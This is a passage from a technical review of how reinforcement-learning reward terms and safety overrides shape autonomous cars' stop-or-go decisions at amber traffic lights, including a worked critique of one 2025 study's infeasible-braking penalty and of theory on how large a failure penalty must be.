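Kesting and colleagues also use this car-following model to calculate the deceleration for the rule. Their example is a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), 50 m from the light. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula, first calculates the gap the driver would like to have. This is the sum of a minimum gap of 2 m, the distance covered in 1.5 s, and a term that grows with the speed of approach:

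2 + 13.9 × 1.5 + 13.9² / (2√(1.4 × 2)) ≈ 80.5 m

In the last term, 1.4 and 2 m/s² are the driver's maximum acceleration and comfortable deceleration. Because the car is already at its desired speed, the braking rate is the maximum acceleration times the square of the desired gap divided by the actual gap:

1.4 × (80.5/50)² ≈ 3.6 m/s²

The car drives on if the safe deceleration is 2 m/s² and stops if it is 4 m/s². In the simulated stop, the car brakes hard at first and settles close to the comfortable deceleration after about 2 s.

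Constant braking from the same position would need only 1.9 m/s², so the simple form of the rule would make the car stop even with a safe value of 2 m/s². The braking model therefore matters as much as the safe value. Kesting and colleagues warn that the rule can fail outright with a less realistic model. With the Optimal Velocity Model, an older car-following formula, a driver who decides to stop may be unable to stop at the light. They also note that the rule has to account for a human reaction time of about 1 s.

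The rule does not depend on the length of the amber. With the Intelligent Driver Model and a safe value of 2 m/s², the car in the example drives on from any distance below about 67 m, but it covers only 42 m in a 3 s amber. If it is between 42 and about 67 m away when the light turns amber, it enters the junction on red. Raising the safe value to 4 m/s² narrows this range to 42–48 m but makes stops harsher.

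*Traffic Control in a Mixed Autonomy Scenario at Urban Intersections* (2021) uses a similar rule for human-driven cars. It calculates the distance a car covers while the driver reacts and then brakes at the maximum deceleration. Cars within that distance treat amber as green, and cars beyond it treat amber as red. At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 s and a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s², the boundary is 50.6 m. A car 50 m from the line therefore drives on, and if the amber lasts 3 s, it crosses 0.3 s after the light turns red. Both rules prevent infeasible braking, but cars can still run the red if the amber is too short.

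### How Autoware.Universe decides

Autoware.Universe is open-source software for driving a car without human supervision under set conditions. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 14 driving tasks in a simulation of Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan. It failed eight tasks but passed the one on responding to a traffic light.

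In that task, the car approached a junction at 5 m/s and the light stayed amber for 4 s. Liu and colleagues varied the time headway, which is the time the car would need to reach the line at its current speed. They designed 40 cases, ran each three times and reported 119 runs. The last two columns of the table follow from the headway and the speed of 5 m/s.

| Decision | Runs | Time headway when the light changed | Distance to the line | Constant deceleration needed to stop |
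|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 98 | 1.93 to 9.76 s | 9.7 to 48.8 m | 1.3 down to 0.3 m/s² |
| Pass | 21 | 0.26 to 1.64 s | 1.3 to 8.2 m | 9.6 down to 1.5 m/s² |

The software passed in every run with a headway of 1.64 s or less and stopped in every run with a headway of 1.93 s or more, so it switches from passing to stopping somewhere between those values. Liu and colleagues judged all 119 decisions normal. A stop counted as normal only if it required a deceleration of no more than 3 m/s², a value engineers commonly assume when they set amber durations.

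The test did not include a dilemma zone. At 5 m/s, the car covers 20 m during the amber and needs only 13.75 m to stop, assuming a 1.5 s delay and comfortable braking at 2 m/s². Many of the stops were therefore optional. For instance, from a headway of 3 s, the car could have crossed one second before red without accelerating, but it stopped. This fits the legal preference for stopping when it is safe.

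Liu and colleagues observed what the software did without examining its rule, and they ran this task at only one speed, so their results do not show whether it switches between stopping and going at a certain headway or at a certain deceleration. The difference is large at higher speeds. At 15 m/s, a headway of 1.64 to 1.93 s corresponds to 25 to 29 m, and stopping from there takes about 4 to 4.6 m/s². A switch at a deceleration of 1.3 to 1.5 m/s² would instead occur about 74 to 87 m from the line. A car that drove on from 74 m would need 4.9 s to reach the line and would run the red after a 4 s amber. A test at 15 m/s with a short amber would distinguish the two possibilities.

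The car ended all 98 stops past the line, by 0.37 to 1.61 m, with a median of 0.97 m. Liu and colleagues graded overshoots of up to 1.2 m as normal, because in the United States a stop line lies at least that far before a pedestrian crossing. By that standard, 73 stops were normal and the other 25 were "assertive", the next grade up.

The car overshot the line even though it had enough room to stop. In 80 of the 98 stops, it began to brake when it needed a deceleration of less than 1 m/s² to stop at the line, and some of the longer overshoots came after more than 9 s of warning. Late notice may have added to the error, since the car overshot by more than 1.3 m in all six stops with the shortest headways. A stopping-distance formula would classify all 98 stops as feasible, but every one would fail a test that required the car to halt before the line.

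## The infeasible-braking penalty in the 2025 intersection study

Kumar and colleagues put a stopping-distance test into the reward, whereas traffic simulators give cars an explicit rule for amber lights. The agent has to learn from the reward when to brake and when to drive on. They intend the test to discourage two mistakes: trying to stop when even maximum deceleration would not be enough, and trying to cross when stopping is safer. However, their formula uses the comfortable deceleration instead of the maximum, so it also penalizes many stops the car could make.

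### The signal term

At every step, the simulator calculates a stopping distance, which Kumar and colleagues call SSD (stopping sight distance):

SSD = vT + v²/2c

Here v is the car's speed, T is a reaction time of 1.5 s and c is the comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s². The signal term of the reward depends on how SSD compares with d, the distance to the stop line.

| Situation | Signal term |
|---|---|
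| Amber, d ≤ SSD, the agent brakes and any leader is past the line | (d/SSD)² − 1 |
| Amber, d > SSD | Reward for the gap to a virtual vehicle at the line |
| Red | Reward for the gap to a virtual vehicle at the line |

The first row is the infeasible-braking penalty. It is zero when d equals SSD and approaches −1 as the car nears the line. At 15 m/s, SSD is 78.75 m, so the penalty per step is −0.21 for braking at 70 m and −0.94 for braking at 20 m. The formula gives no value for a car within SSD that holds its speed or accelerates at amber. The calculations below use zero, which is the natural reading.

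The condition on the leader exempts a car that brakes because the vehicle in front has not yet crossed the line, but not a car whose leader has crossed and then stopped just beyond it. In the second case, the signal term penalizes braking while the following-distance terms favour it.

The size of the penalty does not depend on how hard the agent brakes. At a given distance and speed, an agent that slows at 0.1 m/s² receives the same penalty as one that slows at 4 m/s².

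In the other two rows, the simulator places a virtual vehicle at the line, as earlier traffic models do, and rewards the agent for keeping a suitable gap to it. The desired gap is 2 m plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 s. Kumar and colleagues base the reward on a log-normal curve, a bell curve with a longer tail on one side, and scale it to peak at 1. With their parameters, the formula simplifies to

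exp(−½ (ln(S/S*))²)

where S is the actual gap and S* the desired one. Half the desired gap and twice the desired gap both earn 0.79. A stationary car has a desired gap of 2 m, so it earns the most by waiting 2 m before the line.

The signal term can therefore be positive only when the formula classes a stop as possible. For a car at 15 m/s that holds its speed at amber, the term drops from about 0.51 to zero as the car passes the 78.75 m mark.

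### The other reward terms

The agent receives the weighted sum of six terms at each step, or the collision term alone if it hits something.

| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | As above | 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | (TTC/4)² − 1 if TTC is below 4 s, otherwise 0 | 1.5 |
| Gap to the leader | Up to 1, at the desired gap | 1.5 |
| Acceleration | 0 to −1, reaching −1 at either limit | 0.3 |
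| Jerk | 0 to −1, reaching −1 for a change from +2 to −4 m/s² in one step | 2 |
| Speed limit | −((v − 15)/15)² above 15 m/s, otherwise 0 | 2 |
| Collision | −50 | 50 |

Much of this comes from earlier work on car following. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 1,341 episodes of recorded motorway driving. Their reward also combined time to collision, a log-normal headway curve and jerk. Time to collision fell below 5 s at some point in 8 per cent of the agent's episodes, compared with 35 per cent for the human drivers.

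Zhu and colleagues measured headway in seconds, which works on a motorway but is not suited to stop-and-go traffic at a junction, so Kumar and colleagues measured it in metres.

They also changed the jerk term. Zhu and colleagues squared the jerk, which penalises a sudden change in braking more than a gradual one. Kumar and colleagues take its fourth root, which has the opposite effect, though they do not discuss this. Under their formula, going from no braking to 4 m/s² in a single step incurs a weighted penalty of 1.8, while spreading the change over ten equal steps incurs a total of about 10 before discounting. The term discourages an agent from constantly adjusting its acceleration, but it favours a sudden jump when the agent has to brake.

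### The override

Kumar and colleagues did not rely on the reward alone to prevent collisions. They note that even a fully trained agent may choose an unsafe action, so they added a rule that can replace its command. The rule uses a minimum safe gap to the vehicle in front:

d_safe = vT + (v² − v_L²)/2b

where v_L is the leader's speed and b is the maximum deceleration of 4 m/s². If the gap is shorter than d_safe, the car brakes at 4 m/s² whatever the agent has chosen.

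The override and the amber penalty thus use different decelerations. For a car at 15 m/s behind a stationary vehicle, d_safe is 50.6 m, but SSD is 78.75 m.

When both vehicles travel at the same speed, d_safe reduces to 1.5v. The gap reward peaks at 1.5v + 2 m, only 2 m longer, so when an agent follows at exactly the desired gap, slight braking by the leader is enough to trigger the override.

### Training and results

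Kumar and colleagues trained on 95 recorded and 200 artificial leader trajectories and tested on 63 recorded ones. The recordings all come from one morning rush hour in 2018 at a congested T-junction. They contain no signal timings, so the researchers used timings that another team had inferred from the vehicles' movements: 16 s of green, then 3 s of amber, then red until about 45 s.

Each algorithm trained for 1,200 episodes. The DDPG agent's reward rose for about 400 episodes and then levelled off. The SAC agent's reward fell sharply between episodes 200 and 300, recovered by about episode 600, and finished slightly higher than the DDPG agent's.

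On the 63 test trajectories, neither agent collided with its leader. Both kept shorter gaps than the human drivers, but their times to collision were similar or longer. Average jerk was 0.63 m/s³ for DDPG and 3.25 m/s³ for SAC. Kumar and colleagues caution that position errors in the drone data may exaggerate the human drivers' jerk.

Kumar and colleagues report that jerk was below the comfort limit of 1.5 m/s³ for 9.52 per cent of the time with DDPG, 30.16 per cent with SAC and 31.75 per cent with human drivers. By these figures, DDPG is the least comfortable of the three, yet they conclude that it is the most comfortable, so the percentages probably describe jerk above the limit. The percentages also match 6, 19 and 20 out of 63, so they may be shares of test trajectories rather than of time.

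In another test, an artificial leader braked to a standstill at 6 m/s² and later at 5 m/s², both harder than the following car's limit of 4 m/s². The DDPG and SAC agents both stopped about 2 m behind it. DDPG braked smoothly, but SAC's acceleration fluctuated slightly.

For the traffic light, Kumar and colleagues simulated 128 approaches with the leader already past the stop line, so only the signal affected the agent's decision. They varied when the car entered the area around the junction, from 0 to 45 s after the start of green, and its initial speed, from 0 to 14 m/s. Neither agent ran a red light. In one example, the car crossed during amber. In another, it accelerated sharply for a moment at amber and then braked smoothly to a stop.

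### What the tests can establish

The complete system worked in these simulations, but the results do not show what the penalty contributed. Kumar and colleagues did not report training an agent without the penalty, so an agent with only the virtual vehicle and the other terms might have obeyed the signal just as well. They also did not report a test without the override, or how often it replaced the agent's command. The absence of collisions could be due to what the agent learned, the override, or both.

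The number of tests is also small. Even if the 63 trajectories were independent samples of ordinary driving, a true collision rate of up to 4.6 per cent would produce no collisions at least one time in 20. The evidence is weaker than that because the trajectories all come from one junction on one morning.

The test with the braking leader was less demanding than the leader's deceleration suggests. The leader was travelling at 12.5 m/s before the first emergency stop, according to the speed changes that Kumar and colleagues list. A car following at the desired gap of 20.75 m has that distance plus the 13 m the leader covers while braking, so it needs to brake at only about 2.5 m/s² to stop 2 m behind the leader.

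If the following car held its speed, the override formula would still intervene about a tenth of a second after the leader began to brake, and the following car would immediately brake at 4 m/s². Kumar and colleagues instead describe a smooth, slightly delayed response. The override may have been switched off for this test, or the car may have been following at more than the desired gap. Either would change what can be concluded about the agent from the result.

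The 128 approaches form a grid of chosen start times and speeds, not a random sample of real driving, so 128 successes do not give a failure rate for real junctions. The stated increments give at most 112 combinations (14 start times and 8 speeds), and Kumar and colleagues do not explain the other 16.

Many of the approaches probably never tested the penalty. To study amber, Kumar and colleagues spaced the start times one second apart between 15 and 20 s, when the light changes from green to amber and then to red. But the start time is when the car enters the area. They put that entry point 350 m from the line, though elsewhere they say the signal influences about 200 m of road. Even from 200 m, a car that enters at 15 s and drives at the speed limit covers only 60 m before the light turns red. It is then still 140 m from the line, far outside its SSD of 78.75 m, so the penalty cannot apply.

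Cars that entered earlier, or that arrived during a later cycle, could have been within SSD when the light turned amber. At least one was, since Kumar and colleagues show a car crossing during amber. They do not report how many of the 128 cars were within SSD at that point, or how many of those braked.

A test designed around the moment the light changes gives more information about the decision. Liu and colleagues chose the car's headway at the change to amber for every Autoware.Universe run and recorded when braking began. If the car was at least 6.1 s from the line when the light changed, it did not brake until it was about 5 s away. The same measurements for Kumar and colleagues' agents, at distances on both sides of SSD, would show whether the penalty affects when they start braking.

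### Possible stops that the formula penalizes

A car that brakes at 4 m/s² without delay needs 28.1 m to stop from 15 m/s, but the penalty begins at 78.75 m.

| Distance to the line at 15 m/s | Constant deceleration needed | Penalty for one step of braking |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 1.6 m/s² | 0.21 |
| 60 m | 1.9 m/s² | 0.42 |
| 50 m | 2.3 m/s² | 0.60 |
| 40 m | 2.8 m/s² | 0.74 |
| 28.1 m | 4.0 m/s² | 0.87 |
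| 20 m | 5.6 m/s² | 0.94 |

The penalty has already reached 87 per cent of its maximum when a stop actually becomes impossible, so most of its range distinguishes between stops that are still possible.

Using the comfortable deceleration is reasonable in itself. *VISTA-DZ* (2026), a study that predicts drivers' choices at amber, also describes the classical dilemma zone using a comfortable deceleration and a human reaction time. These values suit human drivers, and avoiding harsh stops reduces the risk of a rear-end collision.

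At 60 m, the car can stop by braking at 1.875 m/s², which is below the comfortable limit, so comfort cannot justify the penalty there. The formula classes the stop as infeasible only because it adds 22.5 m for a reaction time that the simulated car does not have.

### The cheapest way to brake from 60 m

Suppose the light turns amber for 3 s when the car is 60 m from the line, travelling at 15 m/s, with no vehicle between it and the line. The table applies the published signal term to three possible responses, using the study's time step of 0.04 s and discount factor of 0.99. The figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from the trained agents' results, and they exclude the other reward terms.

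| Response | Steps with a penalty | Total discounted penalty during amber | When the light turns red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake steadily at 1.875 m/s² | 75 | 25.5 | 23.4 m left at 9.4 m/s, and the car stops at the line |
| Brake at 4 m/s² for 1 s, then at 1.6 m/s² | 25 | 5.8 | 28.2 m left at 7.8 m/s, and the car can stop |
| Hold 15 m/s | 0 | 0 | 15 m left at 15 m/s, and the car cannot stop |

The steady stop is the best of the three for passengers and other traffic, but it gets the largest penalty. The penalty grows during the stop, from 0.42 to 0.57 per step, because SSD includes the distance covered in 1.5 s, which shrinks more slowly than the braking distance as the car slows.

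Braking hard reduces SSD faster than it uses up the remaining distance. After one second, the car is travelling at 11 m/s with 47 m left, and SSD has fallen to 46.75 m, so the stop counts as feasible and the penalty ends. At the comfortable rate of 2 m/s², it would take 6.25 s for the stop to count as feasible, more than twice the length of the amber.

After the hard braking, the agent has to keep braking at about 1.6 m/s² or more to stay outside SSD. If it coasts for a single step, the car covers 0.44 m and is again within SSD.

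Including the omitted acceleration and jerk terms reduces the advantage of hard braking over steady braking from 19.7 to 16.5. The omitted signal term makes hard braking more attractive, because it becomes positive once d exceeds SSD and the virtual vehicle appears. This adds about 22 to the return over the remaining two seconds of amber. Braking hard first therefore still gives a higher return than steady braking after both corrections.

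This calculation assumes that the simulator compares d with SSD at every step, as the time index in the formula implies. Kumar and colleagues' description could also mean that the simulator compares them only once, when the light changes. In that case, the penalty formula would still apply to the braking car after d exceeded SSD, and (d/SSD)² − 1 would become a positive reward that grew without limit as the car came to rest and SSD fell to zero. They probably didn't intend this, so the step-by-step reading is more plausible.

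However, it has its own drawback, which is that a stop can count as feasible at first and infeasible later. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 80 m from the line and just outside SSD, can stop at the line by braking steadily at 1.4 m/s². After about 0.6 s, d falls below SSD and the penalty begins, although the car is braking exactly as hard as it needs to. By the end of the amber, the penalty has reached 0.17 per step. Any steady stop from 15 m/s that begins between 78.75 m and about 86.6 m from the line also starts to incur the penalty partway through.

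A car that holds its speed avoids the signal penalty until the light turns red. It is then 15 m from the line and would need to brake at 7.5 m/s² to stop, nearly twice its limit, so it crosses one second later. Whether the agent would learn to do this depends on the penalty for crossing on red, which the published reward does not make clear.

### Crossing on red and the collision penalty

The reward has no separate penalty for crossing on red. The virtual vehicle may provide one indirectly, if driving through it counts as a collision. Kumar and colleagues write that the agent should treat the virtual vehicle like a stationary leader, which suggests that driving through it does count, but they do not say so.

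The paper is also unclear about the size of the collision penalty. It sets the collision term at −50 and then lists 50 as its weight. If the simulator multiplies them, as the formula for the total reward requires, a collision reduces the reward by 2,500. But the text describes −50 as the penalty itself and says that 50 was chosen by trying different weights, so the simulator may apply the number only once.

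For the car at 60 m, the two readings disagree on whether crossing on red is better than a steady stop. A car that holds its speed reaches the line after 100 steps, when discounting has reduced a penalty to about 37 per cent. If the collision penalty is 50, crossing on red reduces the return by about 18, compared with 25.5 for a steady stop. If the penalty is 2,500, crossing reduces the return by more than 900, and any stop is better. Hard braking reduces the return least of the three responses under either reading.

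If hitting the virtual vehicle does not count as a collision, crossing on red may reduce the reward very little. When the light turns red with the car 15 m from the line and travelling at 15 m/s, the gap reward is still 0.89, because it depends on the gap and the car's own speed but not on how quickly the gap is closing. The main warning would then be the TTC term, if it applies to the virtual vehicle. It would be −0.94 before weighting, since the car is one second from the line.

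The 128 approaches without a red-light violation do not settle the question. The agents may have learned to stop from collisions with the virtual vehicle, or the cars may rarely have been in a position where crossing on red carried the smaller penalty.

### Whether the override reacts to the virtual vehicle

Kumar and colleagues define the override in terms of the gap to the leader but do not state whether the virtual vehicle counts as a leader. If it does, the override can itself cause infeasible braking.

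The virtual vehicle appears when the car that held its speed is 15 m from the line and travelling at 15 m/s. At that point d_safe is 50.6 m, and the override commands braking at 4 m/s². The car then crosses the line at 10.2 m/s, about 1.2 s after the light turns red, and stops 13 m inside the junction unless the controller releases the brakes. Without braking, it would have crossed after 1 s and driven on. The override would therefore cause the infeasible braking that the penalty was meant to prevent, even though the agent had avoided it throughout the amber.

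The override would also interfere with the steady stop. When the light turns red, that car is 23.4 m from the line and moving at 9.4 m/s. Since d_safe is 25 m, the override would apply maximum braking even though the car was already going to stop at the line.

If the virtual vehicle does not count as a leader, these problems disappear, but the override does not prevent the agent from running a red light. Whether the agent stops then depends entirely on what it has learned.

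### Other ways to reward a stop

Later studies have used a stopping distance differently or have penalized crossing on red directly. Sun and colleagues' controller for electric buses is the closest to the 2025 design. It calculates a stopping distance from a reaction time and a comfortable deceleration, then combines it with a time-based look-ahead to determine when the bus enters a "signal-approach" stage, in which the reward changes. The stage begins early enough for the bus either to time its arrival for a green light or to brake comfortably.

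A cautious stopping distance does less harm in this role. If it is too long, the bus prepares earlier than necessary, but the agent does not lose reward for braking. Sun and colleagues discourage harsh braking with a separate small penalty. They also penalize unscheduled stops, but exempt a bus waiting at a traffic light.

Two other designs penalize crossing on red. *CORAL* (2026), which trains an agent to drive through a city using laser-scanner data, imposes a large penalty for doing so and rewards stopping correctly and moving off on green. The first stage of training omits these rewards, and they increase gradually from the second stage.

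*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trains many simulated cars by having them drive among one another. A car receives a penalty of between 0 and 1 for crossing on red, and a penalty of up to 0.01 for each step with an acceleration or deceleration above 3 m/s². At the top of both ranges, the penalty for one crossing equals the penalty for 100 steps of harsh braking. The researchers draw the values at random to produce varied drivers, so some agents have almost no reason to stop at a red light.

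A penalty for crossing on red requires no assumption about the car's braking. An agent 60 m away can avoid it by stopping gently, and this penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer hard braking. But the agent receives the penalty only at the line, several seconds after the decision that caused it. Kumar and colleagues' penalty gives the agent feedback as soon as it brakes.

A designer could keep that immediate feedback and correct the boundary by using one distance to determine where the formula penalizes braking and another to determine where the virtual vehicle appears. SSD currently determines both. For the car at 15 m/s, the penalty could begin at 28.1 m plus an allowance for the vehicle's real delay, while the virtual vehicle could still appear only beyond a comfortable stopping distance.

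Between the two distances, the signal term would neither penalize nor reward braking, and the agent would have to learn from a penalty for crossing on red. At 60 m, it could then brake at 1.875 m/s² without losing reward from the signal term. At 40 m, it could either pass before the end of a 3 s amber or stop at 2.8 m/s², and the comfort terms would influence the choice. But to choose well, the agent would need to know how long the light had been amber, which its five-number state does not include.

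## How large a penalty must be

Kumar and colleagues chose the size of their collision penalty by trying different weights, as is common. Massiani and colleagues note that designers usually make this choice by rule of thumb. If the penalty is too small, an agent can still get more reward by breaking the rule, as Evans's racing agents did when they lost only 1 for a crash. Whether a large penalty prevents this depends on what the designer penalizes, how late the penalty arrives and how well the agent learns.

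### A large enough penalty on failure

Massiani and colleagues studied penalties on failure itself, such as hitting an obstacle. They assumed a deterministic system, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. They call a controller safe if it never fails from any state in the viability kernel (the states from which failure is still avoidable). The designer wants the safe controller with the highest return G. Searching only among safe controllers is hard, so the designer lets the agent search among all controllers and subtracts a penalty p for failure. The agent then maximizes

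G − pγⁿ

where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps until failure. If the car never fails, the second term is zero.

Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite penalty threshold p* exists for this problem. If the penalty p is above p*, every controller that maximizes the penalized return is safe and achieves the highest return possible for a safe controller. Raising p further does not change which controllers are optimal, because a safe controller never incurs the penalty.

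The proof compares states inside the kernel with states outside it. From any state outside, the car fails within some maximum number of steps N, whatever it does, so the penalty lowers the return by at least pγᴺ. Inside the kernel, the car can follow a safe controller, whose return does not depend on p. When p is large enough, the best return from leaving the kernel is lower than the worst return from staying, so an optimal controller never leaves.

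The same comparison gives a formula for a sufficient threshold:

p* = [R(1 − γᴺ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r₁ − r₂)/γ − V] / γᴺ

Here R is the highest reward for one step outside the kernel, r₁ is the highest reward for a step that ends outside it, and r₂ is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. V is the lowest return that the best safe controller earns from any state in the kernel.

Suppose a car drives at up to 15 m/s towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 4 m/s². Once it is outside the kernel, full braking delays the crash by at most 3.75 s, or 94 steps of 0.04 s. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the formula gives a threshold of at most 161. If every reward lies between −1 and 0, the threshold can be as high as 260. It can be higher in the second case, even though the range of rewards is equally wide, because a crash ends the episode and an agent that loses reward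 at every step can gain by crashing early.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect at junctions without traffic lights. Several agents turned left at higher speeds, which the paper attributes to the negative rewards a slower car would keep accumulating. Every agent also had a collision penalty of 50.

Rewards collected before failure also raise the threshold. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay within a range of distances from a planet, with γ = 0.6. When the satellite earned a reward only for settling at a target point, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 per step for being near the target distance at any speed, it could collect the reward while drifting out of range, and the penalty had to be about 111. With deductions of 1 per step for high speed and a small amount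 for using the thruster, the penalty had to be at least 136.

### How delay weakens a penalty

Suppose an unsafe choice earns 5 more reward than a safe one but leads to failure n steps later, which incurs a penalty p. With a discount factor γ, the safe choice gives the higher return only if p exceeds 5/γⁿ. The table uses γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.04 s.

| Steps until failure | Time until failure | Weight of the penalty | Penalty must exceed |
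|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 1 | 5 |
| 75 | 3 s | 0.47 | 10.6 |
| 250 | 10 s | 0.08 | 62 |
| 500 | 20 s | 0.007 | 761 |

The threshold grows exponentially with the number of steps before the failure. With steps of 0.1 s, a failure 10 s away is only 100 steps away, so the penalty must exceed 13.7 instead of 62. A designer who copies a penalty from another study but not its time step may therefore get a different result.

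Raising γ at first lowers the penalty needed. With γ = 0.999, a penalty of 6.4 is enough for a failure 250 steps away. But Massiani and colleagues show that a longer horizon can also raise the threshold. In their example, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, 5 s away. If it drives off the near end instead, it gains 1 per second while falling and breaks after 1 s. Their formula gives a threshold of 27 for a horizon (the time over which a reward loses about 63 per cent of its weight) of 0.25 s, 4.2 for 1.5 s and 5.4 for 10 s. The threshold rises again at 10 s because the negative rewards on the way to the far end count for more.

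Massiani and colleagues recommend penalizing the earliest state from which failure is certain, so that the penalty is discounted less. For the car approaching the lorry, this means applying the penalty when the car leaves the viability kernel rather than when it crashes up to 3.75 s later.

### Where the theorem stops

Designers can rarely calculate the threshold. The formula requires the longest possible delay before failure and the lowest return from any safe state, and both depend on the viability kernel. Other traffic and changing friction make the kernel much harder to compute than in the lorry example. A designer who knew the kernel exactly could use it to block unsafe actions directly.

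A very large penalty can make learning harder. Massiani and colleagues warn of poor exploration and numerical problems, and expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. Kumar and colleagues' acceleration term differs by only 0.09 per step between comfortable and maximum braking. A critic that also has to fit a drop of 2,500 at a collision may estimate such small differences badly.

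*Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes simulated cars trained to imitate motorway drivers, with penalties for collisions, leaving the road and hard braking. Among penalties from 0 to 5,000, the best results came from 2,000 for a constant penalty and 1,000 for a graded one.

The theorem also describes optimal controllers, but training produces a neural network that only approximates one. In the theorem, the penalty lowers values outside the kernel without affecting those inside. A network shares its parameters across all states, so an update that lowers its estimate for an unsafe state can also change its estimate for a nearby safe state. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty makes such a network safe.

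The theorem also doesn't cover chance events, such as another driver's sudden swerve. If even the best policy has a small chance of crashing, a larger penalty can do harm. Suppose that crossing a junction gives a reward of 5 and carries an unavoidable 1-in-1,000 risk of an immediate crash. A penalty above 5,000 then makes it optimal never to cross.

In *Constrained Training for Guided Feedback Controller*, Gottschalk and Gerdts (2022) trained a network to steer around obstacles without leaving the road. They penalized it wherever its direction of travel deviated too far from guiding directions that point inwards near the road's edges. Simulated drives alone could not guarantee safety everywhere, since they might not visit every state, so the researchers also evaluated this penalty on a grid of points across the whole road. They calculated how much the direction could change between grid points,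 so that a large enough margin at the points would cover the gaps.

The method assumes that the controller can choose the direction of travel freely at every moment. The equivalent assumption is false for braking because a car's speed changes gradually. A grid of distances and speeds could still show where a trained policy brakes infeasibly, but it would not give the same guarantee without further work.

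### Penalizing the outcome or the action

A designer can increase the penalty for crossing on red without lowering the return of any safe policy, because a car that stops or crosses in time never incurs it. The penalty for infeasible braking applies to an action rather than an outcome, so if the boundary between feasible and infeasible braking is wrong, a car can incur it during a safe stop. Increasing the penalty then lowers the return from that stop.

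With Kumar and colleagues' braking penalty, for instance, the car 60 m from the line scores better by crossing on red than by stopping steadily unless the penalty for crossing exceeds about 70, counting only these two terms. Doubling the braking penalty to discourage infeasible stops more strongly also makes running the red light more attractive, so the penalty for crossing must then exceed about 140.

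This agrees with the theorem. A penalty on a feasible stop is a negative reward inside the viability kernel, and such rewards can increase the failure penalty required. Negative rewards outside the kernel cannot increase it, and Massiani and colleagues call them benign. But their analysis treats every failure alike, so a penalty on braking just outside the kernel would count as benign even if it led the car to hit a lorry at 54 km/h instead of at walking pace.

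A larger penalty makes overestimating the stopping distance more harmful, but it doesn't correct for underestimating it, which leaves some infeasible braking unpenalized.

### Added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers sometimes add reward only to help an agent learn faster, a practice known as reward shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and adds the following amount at each step:

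F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Over a whole episode, these additions cancel in pairs. For example, the first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second, after discounting, subtracts it. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return from that state changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

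This lets designers apply a late penalty earlier. Suppose the penalty for crossing on red is 50, and the potential is −50 in every state from which the car can no longer avoid crossing on red and zero everywhere else. The agent loses 49.5 on the step that takes it into such a state and gets back 0.5 on each later step. At the line, it receives 50 from the shaping term, which cancels the penalty for crossing. If the car crosses 100 steps after the mistake, the total discounted loss is 18.3 with or without shaping, but with shaping the large deduction comes at the moment of the mistake.

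A misplaced boundary does less harm with potential-based shaping than with an infeasible-braking penalty. If the potential is −50 in a state from which the car can still stop, the agent loses 49.5 on entering that state but recovers the full discounted amount by the time it has stopped, so stopping remains as good a choice as before. The optimal policy does not change, although the shaping may slow learning, and a network trained for a limited time may end up with a different policy.

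The infeasible-braking penalty is not potential-based, because when the agent brakes at 60 m and loses 0.42, no later step returns that amount. Potential-based shaping could not entirely replace the penalty, because if infeasible braking gives the highest return without shaping, it also does so with shaping. The designer would first need a suitable penalty on the outcome.

### Constant, graded and speed-dependent penalties

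A constant penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward whenever the agent crosses a threshold, while a graded penalty grows with the size of the violation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried both for hard braking. The constant version subtracted 1,000 for braking at 3 m/s² or more. The graded version rose steadily from zero at 2 m/s² to 500 at 3 m/s² and stayed at 500 for harder braking.

| Braking rate | Constant penalty | Graded penalty |
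|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 m/s² | 0 | 250 |
| 2.9 m/s² | 0 | 450 |
| 3.1 m/s² | 1,000 | 500 |
| 6 m/s² | 1,000 | 500 |

With the constant penalty, an agent gains nothing by easing its braking from 6 m/s² to 4 m/s², and it is not penalized at 2.9 m/s². The graded penalty starts below 3 m/s² but is also flat above it. Both penalties reduced collisions, hard braking and driving off the road compared with imitation alone. The agent trained with the graded penalty matched the recorded drivers' movements more closely, but that penalty was also smaller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shape.

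Grading an infeasible-braking penalty reduces the effect of small errors in the boundary. If the estimated stopping distance is 1 m too long, a constant penalty applies in full to some stops that the car can just make. Kumar and colleagues' penalty starts at zero at the boundary, so the same error penalizes those stops only slightly. Grading does not help much when the boundary is off by 50 m, as it is in their formula for a car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake immediately.

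Chae, Kang and colleagues made a collision penalty depend on speed in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained an agent to brake for a pedestrian who might step into the road. Every 0.1 s, the agent chose among no braking and decelerations of 2.9, 5.9 and 9.8 m/s². It used a deep Q-network (DQN) to estimate the return from each action and picked the action with the highest estimate.

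Chae and colleagues set the collision penalty at 100 + 0.01v², where v is the car's speed. They included the speed term so that the agent would slow down even when a collision was unavoidable. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the highest speed they tested, the term adds only 2.8 to the fixed 100.

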